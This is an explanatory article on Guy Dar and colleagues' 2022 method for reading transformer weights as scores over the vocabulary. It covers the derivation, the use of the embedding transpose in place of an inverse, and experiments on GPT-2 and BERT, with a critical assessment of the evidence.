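# Guy Dar on reading transformer weights in embedding space

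## Reading transformers as words before 2022

Guy Dar is a researcher in natural language processing and the first author of *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, a 2022 paper on reading a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as lists of words. Dar and co-authors Ankit Gupta and Jonathan Berant were then at the Blavatnik School of Computer Science at Tel Aviv University, and the other co-author, Mor Geva, was at the Allen Institute for AI. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to translate all the main weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, into scores over the words of its vocabulary. The translation takes only matrix multiplication, without running the model on any text. The paper appeared at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to the author page *Guy Dar* in the association's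 anthology.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts how a text continues. A tokenizer first splits the text into items from a fixed vocabulary, each a whole word or part of one. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Dar's paper mostly studies, has 50,257 vocabulary items. The embedding matrix, E, holds a vector of d numbers for each item. In the medium-sized GPT-2, d is 1,024.

At each position in the text, the model starts with the item's vector and passes it through a stack of layers, 24 in GPT-2 medium. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state h by E. The product hE has one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next item. GPT-2 uses the same table E for the starting vectors and the final scores, though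 some other models use separate tables.

Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised the view of the hidden state as a "residual stream", a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Multiplication by E distributes over this sum, so that (a + b)E = aE + bE, and one can therefore split the scores into contributions from separate parts of the network. This leaves out layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and the constant bias terms, both of which the papers discussed here mostly set aside.

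Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward module. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads working in parallel (16 per layer in GPT-2 medium). Each head has four weight matrices, which act in pairs:

- The query-key matrix, W_QK, is the product of the query weights and the transposed key weights. For hidden states x and y at two positions, the number x W_QK yᵀ, after scaling and softmax, sets how much the first position attends to the second.
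- The value-output matrix, W_VO, is the product of the value and output weights. When a position attends to y, the head adds y W_VO to its residual stream, in proportion to the attention.

Both products are d × d matrices, and neither depends on the text.

The feed-forward module treats each position separately. Its neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium, each have two weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The module's output is the sum over all neurons of f(x·k)v, where x is the hidden state and f is a simple nonlinear function. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires on x, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

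In most writing on machine learning, "embedding space" means the space of dense vectors in which a model computes. Dar, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space — Explained*, a post for Towards Data Science, calls that the feature space and uses "embedding space" for the space with one coordinate per vocabulary item. A hidden state of GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates in feature space and 50,257 in embedding space. Dar compares a vector in embedding space to a weighted sum of words, much like the word counts that older text classifiers used, except that the weights may be negative and need not add up to one.

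### Hidden states first, then weights

The model multiplies only its last hidden state by E, but the same can be done to a hidden state from any earlier layer. The highest-scoring vocabulary items then show which continuations the model favours at that layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and named the technique the logit lens. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit it as the first technique to project a language model's intermediate states onto its vocabulary.

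A network could in principle use different coordinates in every layer, so it is not obvious that hidden states from middle layers can be read as words. Dar explains why they can by pointing to the residual stream, where a layer usually adds little compared with the hidden state already there, so a middle state is not so different from a final one. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) provide some quantitative support in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They projected hidden states from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text onto its vocabulary. In the bottom few layers, the top vocabulary item already matched the model's final prediction in roughly a third of cases, and the share rose quickly from layer 10 onwards.

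The lens only works by running the model on a text, and it can show that the favoured words changed between two layers but not which weights changed them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language model.

Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure to analyze the weights. They reasoned that since the residual stream is only a sum of what heads and neurons add to it, one can multiply out the weights to see how each part connects to the output scores. They did this for very small transformers, with at most two layers and no feed-forward modules.

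With no layers, such a model can only multiply the current item's embedding by the output table, which gives a table of which items tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An attention layer adds one term per head, with the head's weights between embedding matrices. This gives two tables per head, each with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. The table built from W_QK shows how strongly one item attends to another earlier in the text. The table built from W_VO shows how attending to an item affects the score of every possible next item. Together, the tables give three-item patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind".

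These tables explain some odd behaviour. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table pairs "keep" with "in" and "at" while the other separately pairs it with "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. They also found, using a summary statistic they regard as imperfect, that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were mainly devoted to copying, which means raising the probability of the items they attended to.

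For a one-layer model the reading is close to exact, since the head's input is the embedding of a vocabulary item (plus information about its position). In the second layer, the input also includes the output of the first-layer heads, so the single query-key table becomes a sum of several terms. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads by working through these terms. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. They did this even on repeated sequences of random items, which is good evidence for the mechanism Elhage and colleagues described.

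But the method did not scale easily. One table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries, and the number of paths through the network grows quickly with depth. The method also left out the feed-forward modules, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness of their work. Dar and colleagues describe the technique as innovative but say it could not be extended.

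### Feed-forward values as groups of words

Geva and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers, which Elhage and colleagues left out. Their 2020 paper treated each neuron in these layers as a memory entry, with a key that detects a pattern in the text so far and a value that holds a prediction of what comes next. To interpret a key, they measured how strongly it fired on every prefix (the opening words of a sentence) in the model's training data. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 prefixes on which it fired most strongly. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys sampled. For instance, one key in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on text about television shows.

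They read the values directly, by projecting each one with E. If the memory picture is right, the top item in a value's projection should often be the word that follows the text that most strongly activates its key. From layer 11 upwards, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far more than the 0.0004% expected from random guessing but still a small minority. In layers 1 to 10, the agreement was close to zero. They suggest that the lower layers may not use the same coordinates as the output, but leave the question open.

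Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, got better results by asking whether the top words of a value v belong together, instead of whether the value predicts one particular next word. The reasoning is that the residual stream is additive, so a neuron that fires with coefficient m adds m·v to the hidden state and m(v·e_w) to the score of each item w, where e_w is the item's embedding. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, this multiplies the probability of w by exp(m(v·e_w)). The weights fix the ranking of items by v·e_w, and only m depends on the text.

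Graduate students then looked at the top 30 items for each value in a sample and marked any pattern shared by at least four items. One value in GPT-2 had "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" among its top items, and another had "which, whose, whom, where, who". People can find patterns in noise, so the study included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top items that fit a pattern | Real values | Random vectors |
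|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model (16 layers) | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 37% | 16% |

The gap held across all layers, unlike the next-word matches of 2020, but most of the top items in GPT-2 fitted no pattern the annotators could name. Geva and colleagues think the figures are underestimates, because the task is hard (annotating one vector took 8.5 minutes on average) and many items are word fragments or need specialist knowledge. They also note that values may combine into meanings that none has alone.

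An intervention gives stronger evidence than the annotation because it tests whether the words are related to what the neuron does. Geva and colleagues spent under five minutes picking ten GPT-2 values whose top words suggested safety or politeness, then fixed the coefficients of those values at a high level. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

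Dar joined this line of work as third of eight authors on *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), an interface that lets a user follow a prediction through GPT-2 and intervene in it. For a given text, it shows the top-ranked next words before and after each layer's feed-forward update, along with the ten neurons that contributed most. Clicking on a neuron shows the top words of its value. For the input "This book is for", the top-ranked words in the lower half of the network concern purpose ("example", "sale"). From layer 12 they begin to shift towards readers, and by layer 20 the list starts with "anyone, beginners, adults".

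The user can also switch any value on or off throughout text generation. Switching a value off sets its coefficient to zero, and switching it on sets the coefficient to that of the most active neuron in the layer. The user can find candidates with a keyword search of all the values or by browsing clusters of similar ones. In one demonstration, GPT-2 continued "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". A search for "software", "developer" and "engineer" found two suitable values, and with both switched on, the top continuations became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". In another demonstration, five or six values were enough to make restaurant reviews positive or negative, though the evidence is a few sample continuations, some barely fluent ("good, good food, good staff, good people").

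LM-Debugger covers only the feed-forward values. Researchers still had to search through training text to read a key, and they had no comparable way to read the attention weights of a full-sized model. Dar's paper was an attempt to read these remaining weights as words too.

### Why Dar wanted to read weights

Dar argues that it becomes crucial to understand how transformers arrive at their output as more sensitive applications rely on them. Transformers are often biased, for instance about gender or race, may repeat falsehoods from conspiratorial material on the internet, and sometimes produce abusive language. Dar also cites the limits of other methods.

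Most methods for interpreting transformers run the model on example texts, and often compute gradients as well. Dar and colleagues object that this takes too much computation and that many models are too large for most practitioners to run at all, whereas projecting a single weight vector takes a fraction of the computing power and memory. They also object that what a researcher learns from one set of inputs may not hold for others. For example, the 2020 study of feed-forward keys used the entire training set, but a key that fires on television shows in Wikipedia articles might also fire on something that Wikipedia does not contain.

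## How the 2022 paper turns every weight into words

Projecting a feed-forward value with E makes sense because the model adds the value to the residual stream, which it multiplies by E at the end. This reasoning does not cover a feed-forward key, because the model never adds a key to anything. The model only takes the key's inner product with a hidden state, which gives a single number. The query and key weights of the attention heads pose the same problem. Dar and colleagues solve it by rewriting the inner product as a sum over the vocabulary.

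### Rewriting an inner product

Take a hidden state x and a weight vector w, each with d numbers. The product xE has one score for each vocabulary item. To get from these scores back to x, one needs a matrix E′ for which EE′ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. E′ is then a right inverse of E. One exists if the vocabulary has at least d items and no row of E is a combination of the other rows. With w written as a column, it follows that

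x·w = x(EE′)w = (xE)(E′w).

Both factors on the right have one number per vocabulary item. The inner product multiplies the two numbers for each item and adds up the results. If the numbers in xE are scores for words, the numbers in E′w are the weights that w puts on those words. For a feed-forward key, Dar describes xE as the model's current prediction and the inner product as a measure of how well that prediction matches the concept in the key.

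The algebra is exact, but it doesn't by itself show that a key has a meaning in words, because it would also hold if E were a table of random numbers. And since the vocabulary is much larger than d, E has infinitely many right inverses. They all give the same inner product, but they can put different words at the top of E′w. So the claim that a key has a meaning in words also depends on the premise that xE is readable in every layer and on a good choice of E′.

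### The rule for each kind of weight

Weights that write to the residual stream, such as feed-forward values, can be translated into words with E alone, as in the earlier work of Geva and colleagues. Translating weights that read from the stream requires E′.

The value-output matrix does both. When a position attends to a hidden state y, the head writes yW_VO, and projecting this gives

yW_VO E = (yE)(E′W_VO E).

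The matrix E′W_VO E has a row and a column for every vocabulary item. Dar and colleagues call it a transition matrix because it turns one set of scores over the vocabulary into another. Each row stands for an item the head attends to, and each column for an item whose score changes as a result.

The query-key matrix reads from two positions at once, so it needs E′ on both sides:

xW_QK yᵀ = (xE)(E′W_QK E′ᵀ)(yE)ᵀ.

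Here each entry describes how strongly one item attends to another. Elhage and colleagues computed the same kinds of table for very small models. In a deeper model, xE and yE each have tens of thousands of nonzero scores. The attention between two positions depends on all of the table's entries, but the top-k list shows only the largest.

One can also take a head apart before projecting it. The product of two matrices equals a sum of columns of the first times rows of the second, so

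W_VO = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … ,

where aⱼ is a column of the head's value weights and oⱼ is a row of its output weights. Each term is a matrix of rank one, meaning that everything it writes lies along a single direction. Dar and colleagues call the vectors aⱼ and oⱼ subheads. The number of terms is d divided by the number of heads per layer, which is 64 in GPT-2 medium. Applied to a hidden state y, the sum becomes (y·a₁)o₁ + (y·a₂)o₂ and so on. This has the same form as a feed-forward module, with aⱼ as the key and oⱼ as the value, but without the nonlinear function. W_QK splits into pairs of query and key subheads in the same way.

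Subheads are much easier to read than a whole head, since each gives a list of 50,257 scores instead of a table of billions. But they are less well defined, because mixing a head's 64 value columns and undoing the mixing in its output rows changes every subhead while leaving W_VO unchanged.

| Weight | Exact projection | Projection used for reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | vE | vE |
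| Feed-forward key k | kE′ᵀ | kE |
| Query-key matrix | E′W_QK E′ᵀ | EᵀW_QK E |
| Value-output matrix | E′W_VO E | EᵀW_VO E |
| Output subhead o | oE | oE |
| Value, query or key subhead a | aE′ᵀ | aE |

The last column replaces E′ with Eᵀ, the transpose of the embedding matrix. This does not affect feed-forward values. The replacement is made once each for feed-forward keys and value-output matrices and twice for query-key matrices, so any error it causes should matter most for query-key matrices.

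### A worked example

Suppose a model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four items, with the vectors France = (1, 0), Paris = (0, 1), Canada = (−1, 0) and Ottawa = (0, −1). One of its heads has the value-output matrix

W_VO = [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

When the head attends to France, it writes (1, 0)W_VO = (0, 1), which is the vector for Paris. When it attends to Canada, it writes (0, −1), the vector for Ottawa. When it attends to either city, it writes nothing. Computing EᵀW_VO E gives all of this at once:

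| Attended item | France | Paris | Canada | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ottawa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs (France, Paris) and (Canada, Ottawa) tie for the highest score, 1. Someone who saw only these two pairs would reasonably conclude that the head maps countries to their capitals.

In this model EEᵀ = 2I, so Eᵀ/2 is an exact right inverse of E. Using it in place of Eᵀ would halve every score in the table and leave the order unchanged.

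This head has rank one, so a single pair of subheads, a = (1, 0) and o = (0, 1), describes it. France is at the top of the list for a, and Paris is at the top of the list for o. Canada and Ottawa are at the bottom, with scores of −1. Reversing the signs of both vectors would leave the head unchanged but put Canada and Ottawa on top, so one has to read both ends of a subhead's list.

If France's vector were ten times longer, (10, 0), and nothing else changed, the score of (France, Paris) would rise to 10, while (Canada, Ottawa) would stay at 1. The ranking would change even though the head's weights were the same. With the standard exact inverse, the scores would be 10/101 and 1/101, so the ratio would still be ten to one. A real transformer rescales its hidden states before a head uses them, which would largely cancel the difference in length, but the projection omits that step. In a full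 vocabulary, a few items with long vectors could therefore fill much of a top-50 list.

### Why the transpose replaces the inverse

The usual choice of right inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, E⁺ = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹. Dar and colleagues use it to move hidden states from one model to another, which doesn't require anyone to read the scores. For interpretation they use Eᵀ, because a person reads only the highest-scoring tokens. The equation x·w = (xE)(E′w) holds for the full sum over the vocabulary, but it may fail badly if the reader keeps only a few dozen terms.

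They therefore ask for an inverse that survives truncation. Let keep-k be the operation that keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. For two vectors x and y, the requirement is that

keep-k(xE)·keep-k(yE′ᵀ) ≈ x·y.

E⁺ may do badly here because its factor (EEᵀ)⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the embedding vectors are large and magnifies those in which they are small. The top items of yE⁺ᵀ may then differ from those of yE, even though the full sum comes out right. If EEᵀ were a multiple of I, as in the example with France and Canada, E⁺ and Eᵀ would give the same ranking. Dar and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that real embedding matrices do not have this property, but argue that the matrices come close enough for Eᵀ to be a legitimate compromise.

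To test this, they drew 300 random vectors from a normal distribution and compared each pair's true inner product with the truncated one at k = 1,000. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match up to scale. Eᵀ scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10.

They then repeated the comparison over a range of k with random vectors, feed-forward values and hidden states. For k from 10 to 500, Eᵀ did better than the pseudo-inverse on the first two and about equally well on hidden states. For the larger values they tested, from 512 to 30,000, they report that the pseudo-inverse does better. In GPT-2 large, the scores zigzag as k changes.

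These results are hard to reconcile. In the first test, Eᵀ had a large advantage at k = 1,000, but that value lies between 512 and 1,024, where the order is supposed to have reversed already. The curves for random vectors may cross only at a higher k, but then the reversal does not hold over the whole range listed. There is also no obvious reason for GPT-2 large to behave so differently from the smaller GPT-2 models.

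People usually read lists of 30 to 100 items, and in that range the evidence favours Eᵀ. The reversal still matters for the theory because it shows that Eᵀ is not close to a true inverse. Dar and colleagues write that it becomes an increasingly bad inverse as k grows, except on hidden states, where it keeps working well. The test also differs from how the lists are used, because keep-k retains large negative scores, while a top-k list shows only the highest positive ones.

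Dar and colleagues suspect that Eᵀ works because training uses the same table to turn items into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores for items, so the two directions should fit each other. Their second argument needs no inverse. If a hidden state is a sum of vectors that each stand for a concept, and the inner product measures similarity, then a feed-forward key is a detector that responds when its concept is present. Testing the key on the embedding of every vocabulary item shows what it detects, and the list of responses is kE. For a value-output matrix, one can feed the head the embedding of item i and measure how similar its output is to the embedding of item j, which gives one entry of EᵀW_VO E.

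The two arguments lead to the same numbers, but the numbers mean different things in each. In the derivation, xE is a prediction, so "France" at the top of a key's list means that the neuron fires when the model predicts "France" as the next word. In the detector argument, the list shows which input words activate the neuron, so "France" means that the current text is about France. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input words and predictions, so we can't tell from the projection alone which interpretation is correct.

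### What the derivation assumes

The derivation leaves out bias terms and layer normalisation. GPT-2 normalises the last hidden state before multiplying it by E, so the normalisation is strictly part of the projection. Dar and colleagues found that projecting weights without it works well in practice, though they apply it when they project hidden states. Leaving it out can change the order of a list, because normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Normalisation also divides the whole vector by one number, but this doesn't affect the order.

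The derivation also assumes a linear output layer, which computes scores by multiplying the last hidden state by E alone. BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, applies a nonlinear transformation first. Dar and colleagues cite the shortcomings of their framework as one reason they worked mostly on GPT-2, and say they believe such nonlinearities can be handled.

The most important assumption is that all layers share one basis, so a given direction in feature space stands for the same words in layer 3 as in layer 24. Dar argues that each layer changes the residual stream only a little, which is well supported for the last layers but less so for the early ones.

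Even if all of this holds, a weight may do something that words do not capture. For instance, a head might attend to the previous position regardless of which word is there, and its query-key matrix would still produce a list of top word pairs. Dar and colleagues accept that factors outside the vocabulary may be involved.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Dar's method multiplies weights by the output table, as the logit lens does with hidden states, on the assumption that all layers share a basis. The logit lens shows which words the model favours at one point in one text, while a projected weight describes what a component tends to do in any text.

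The logit lens is easier to check than a reading of the weights because one can compare its reading of a hidden state with the network's actual prediction, whereas a weight vector has no corresponding prediction. Tests of the logit lens are therefore some of the best available evidence on the shared-basis assumption.

Nora Belrose and colleagues ran such a test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model (a family from Meta), the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current word instead of a plausible next word.

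They also measured whether the lens consistently favours some vocabulary items, by comparing its average probabilities over many texts with those of the model's final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits. The difference was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. The logit lens in effect sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, although their average may be far from zero. The hidden states also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among coordinates becomes less similar the further apart two layers are, and it often changes sharply at the final layer.

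The tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer, it replaces the hidden state h with hA + b before the usual projection, where A is a d × d matrix and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to match the resulting prediction as closely as possible to the model's final one. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which suggests that the basis changes gradually.

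Only one of the two problems carries over to weights. The constant b cancels out when one asks what a single feed-forward value adds to the hidden state, so a missing average does not distort the value's word list. A change of basis does. If A is the right translation for a layer, one should read its values as vAE instead of vE. Keys need the opposite correction, because

x·k = (xAE)(E′A⁻¹kᵀ),

so a key's word list comes from E′A⁻¹kᵀ. Using plain E for both, as Dar and colleagues do, is correct only if A is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

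However, the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so A can also include some of the computation that later layers typically do. A large A therefore does not prove that the coordinates have changed. The drift in the hidden states is more direct evidence against a single shared basis.

Belrose and colleagues say the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, the model used in most of Dar's examples. Readable word lists from GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence that the same projection would work on GPT-Neo or BLOOM.

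## What the paper's experiments showed

Dar and colleagues tested the projection on GPT-2 and BERT in 2022. In some experiments they looked for patterns in the word lists it produced. In others they compared projected weights with a running model or with the weights of another model. The comparisons are better evidence than the lists because they depend less on someone picking good examples.

### Reading heads and neurons

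Dar and colleagues computed the value-output table over the vocabulary for each of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads and looked at the highest-scoring pairs of items. They then chose some heads by hand and printed the top 50 pairs for each. The paper numbers layers and heads from 0.

| Head | Some of the top 50 pairs | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 7 | (Ram, Ramos), (Hug, Hughes), (Jac, Jacobs) | Word pieces and full names |
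| Layer 20, head 9 | (on, behalf), (during, periods), (under, regime) | Prepositions and nouns that follow them |
| Layer 16, head 2 | (Vancouver, Canucks), (Alberta, Calgary), (Canberra, Austral) | Places, mostly in Canada and Australia |
| Layer 19, head 4 | (realise, Whilst), (colour, Whilst), (tyres, Whilst) | British usage |

The top fifty pairs are far more coherent than fifty drawn at random from about 2.5 billion would be, but some of that coherence comes from the embedding matrix alone. Items with similar vectors get similar scores, so if "broadcast" is in one top pair, "broadcasting" and "broadcasters" are likely to be in others, whatever the head does. The link between the two sides of a pair is better evidence about the head, but the paper doesn't include a comparison with random matrices, which would have shown how much better.

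One item can also take up most of a list, as in the British list, where 45 of the 50 pairs have "Whilst" as their second item. The head may well respond to British spelling, but the list shows little of its effect on words other than "Whilst".

The selection of heads is a bigger problem. The final version prints value-output lists for 12 of the 384 heads (about 3%), all in the upper half of the network, where the shared-basis assumption is most likely to hold. The paper does not estimate how many of the other 372 are readable. Eight of the 12 lists also leave out pairs of an item with itself. This makes the lists more interesting but hides copying, which Elhage and colleagues had found was what most heads in their one-layer model mainly did.

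It is also unclear which item in each pair is the attended one. According to the final version, the attended item comes first and the item whose score rises comes second. Dar and colleagues printed the same pairs in reverse in the first version, and they also described one head differently. That head pairs "R" with "senal" (as in "arsenal") and "G" with "vernment". The first version describes it as guessing the first letter of a word, while the final version says only that it pairs the first letter with the last piece. The final version explains that transposing the table puts the attended item first, but the rows of E′W_VO E already stand for attended items, so transposing it should put them second. "On" before "behalf" is the more natural order, but one would have to run the head on text to be sure.

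The query-key lists are less clean. One head in layer 17 mostly pairs legal terms, such as "legal" with "sentencing", but its list also includes "recruited" with "recruits". A head in layer 0 pairs numbers, such as 59 with 27 and 212 with 39, without an obvious rule. A head in layer 11 pairs "democracies" with "governments" but also "psychiat" with "Mechdragon". These results fit the expectation that replacing the inverse with Eᵀ degrades query-key matrices most, though nine hand-picked lists are too few to establish it.

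Dar and colleagues drew their feed-forward examples at random from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value had at least 15% overlap between their top-100 lists. One neuron, in layer 21, has months at the top of both lists. Another, in layer 17, has "responsibility", "duties" and "oversee". Dar and colleagues write that the examples show how keys and values often revolve around similar topics, but this overlap filter guarantees the similarity in these examples. A neuron could also be readable and fail the filter, for instance if its key responds to countries and its value promotes currencies.

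An appendix has a fairer test of whether keys and values are related. For each key and its own value in every layer, it divides the number of items their top-100 lists share by the number of distinct items in the two lists. It then repeats this after shuffling the pairs within the layer. True pairs overlap more than shuffled ones, and the same holds for value and output subheads and for query and key subheads. But the overlap is small. Judging by the scales of the charts, the average in the best layer is roughly 0.08 for feed-forward pairs, or about 15 shared items out of 100, and roughly 0.02 for query and key subheads, or about four.

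Dar and colleagues also used the projection in reverse, to search for neurons by topic. They averaged the embeddings of a few seed words, subtracted the mean embedding of the whole vocabulary, and ranked all feed-forward values by their inner product with the result. For "cm", "kg" and "inches", the top-ranked value's list included "hours", "miles", "pounds" and "kilometers". Most of the words on the list besides the seed words are also units, which the search does not guarantee, because it selects only for a high score on the seed words. The paper shows the third-ranked value for programming languages and the second-ranked value for animals, but not the values ranked above them.

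### Comparing the lists with a running model

To check the lists without relying on human judgement, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment analysis. At every position and layer, they took the hidden state h and the m weight vectors that were most active in computing it. They then measured how many of the hidden state's top 100 vocabulary items appeared in the top-100 list of at least one of those vectors:

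R_k = |top-k(h) ∩ (top-k(w₁) ∪ … ∪ top-k(w_m))| / k, with k = 100.

If R_k is 0.3, the active vectors' lists include 30 of the hidden state's top 100 items. The score rises with m, whose value the paper does not state, so it means little on its own. Dar and colleagues therefore compared it with a baseline that used the same active vectors but a hidden state drawn at random from all those collected. This baseline controls for items that appear on almost every list.

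The matching hidden state scored higher than the random one for feed-forward keys and values and for the value and output subheads of attention. Judging by the charts, the best layer scored about 0.3 for feed-forward values and 0.14 for keys. Dar and colleagues reasonably conclude that the active weights mirror the hidden states "at least to some extent".

Unlike the hand-picked lists, this experiment covers whichever vectors were active, not just the readable ones, and it connects the vectors' word lists to what happens when the model processes text. The result for keys matters more than the higher one for values, because the model adds active values to the hidden state, so the values' words should appear there anyway.

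But the test cannot show that the words are meaningful. A key is active when it points in a similar direction to the hidden state, and vectors that point in similar directions tend to get overlapping word lists even if E is a table of random numbers. Repeating the test with a random table would have shown how much of the overlap depends on the real vocabulary. The baseline may also be too easy to beat, because if the random hidden states came from other layers, some of the gap could come from general differences between layers.

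A second version of the test compared the active vectors in every layer with the last hidden state, which produces the prediction. The vectors again overlapped more with that state than with a random one. This is somewhat stronger evidence for the lower layers, since many later layers have added to the hidden state by then. But this version has the same problem with random tables.

### What changes when GPT-2 learns to judge films

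Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. It is a good test because researchers know in advance what the weights should learn. Dar and colleagues added a classification head (an output layer that labels a review as positive or negative) to the 12-layer GPT-2 base, then trained the head and the model's top three layers on IMDB reviews. They subtracted the old weights from the new ones and projected the differences into embedding space.

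For each kind of weight, Dar and his co-authors sampled four difference vectors at random from each of the three layers and counted how many had a relevant pattern. They read both ends of each vector's word list, since a vector may point towards praise or away from it. One feed-forward key in layer 9 had "amazing", "wonderful" and "masterpiece" at the top. Another had "incompetence", "useless" and "pointless" at the top and "versatile" and "inspiring" at the bottom.

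| Weight | Role | Vectors with a relevant pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward keys | Read from the residual stream | 12 of 12 |
| Value subheads (W_V) | Read | 12 of 12 |
| Query subheads (W_Q) | Read | 10 of 12 |
| Key subheads (W_K) | Read | 7 of 12 |
| Feed-forward values | Write to the residual stream | 0 of 12 |
| Output subheads (W_O) | Write | 0 of 12 |

The samples are small, and the authors judged the lists themselves without mixing in random vectors as a control. Still, the gap between 41 of 48 and 0 of 24 is too large for lenient judging to explain.

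This difference is the opposite of what the theory suggests. The theory began with feed-forward values because projecting them needs no inverse, but the changes were readable only in the weights whose projection uses Eᵀ in place of the inverse. Dar and colleagues call this curious and do not explain it.

A likely explanation is that gradient descent changes keys and values differently. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to a neuron's output, f(x·k)v. One training step on one example changes the key k by a multiple of the hidden state x, and the value v by a multiple of g. So a key accumulates hidden states, which are readable as words in the top layers of GPT-2. A value accumulates gradients, which in this experiment come from the new classification head instead of E, so there is little reason to expect them to be readable as words. In ordinary pretraining, the gradient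 at the last hidden state is a weighted sum of embedding vectors, which could explain why the original values are readable.

The classification head fits this account too. It reads the last hidden state, and its weight changes project to words such as "cherish" and "passions" for positive reviews and "bland" and "mediocre" for negative ones. If the account is right, the projection of a value depends on what the model was trained to output, so projection may not reveal what fine-tuning changed in some kinds of weight.

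### Matching the layers of separately trained models

If embedding space depends only on the vocabulary, weights from different models should be comparable there. Dar and colleagues tested this on MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds. They projected the weight vectors of two models into embedding space, using each model's own embedding matrix, and correlated every vector in one with every vector in the other. For each pair of layers, they averaged the absolute values of the correlations, since two models may store the same information with opposite signs.

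This gives a table with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching of layers with the highest total similarity. Layers mostly matched the layer with the same number in the other model, for every kind of weight and several pairs of seeds. When Dar and colleagues compared the raw weights without projecting them, the matching looked random.

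The failure in feature space is expected. Nothing makes two models trained from different seeds use their coordinates in the same way, so correlating their raw weights coordinate by coordinate is meaningless. The projection gives the models common reference points, because it describes each weight by its inner products with the same roughly 30,000 vocabulary items. The experiment is good evidence that these reference points are stable across seeds, and it doesn't rely on hand-picked examples.

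In the explanatory post, Dar says the result shows that the two models learned the same concepts in the same layers, but it is weaker evidence for that claim. BERT-base has 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, so each average covers over nine million pairs of neurons. A general property of a layer, such as how strongly its weights favour common words, could produce the match without any two neurons having the same meaning. Matching individual neurons would test the claim better.

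Dar and colleagues also take the result as a sign that BERT's nonlinear output layer, which the derivation does not cover, is not a major obstacle in practice.

### Stitching two models together

Stitching is the most direct test of a shared space because the translation must preserve enough information for another network to use. Dar and colleagues transferred hidden states from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, with its original weights, to the GPT-2 base already fine-tuned on film reviews. They ran a review through GPT-2 medium up to some layer, multiplied the hidden states by E_A E_B⁺, and fed the result into the three fine-tuned layers of GPT-2 base. E_A is the embedding matrix of GPT-2 medium, and E_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the one in GPT-2 base. Their product converts each hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 768 by way of the vocabulary, and requires no training.

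In the experiment as described, the fine-tuned layers received hidden states from the pretrained model. The paper's introduction describes the reverse, moving a fine-tuned classifier's representations into a model that was only pretrained.

Three of 11 runs with different random seeds reached about 70% accuracy when the hidden states came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. Guessing would give 50%, and the other eight runs were not significantly better than that. The introduction describes this result as an "impressive accuracy of 70%" in 30% of cases.

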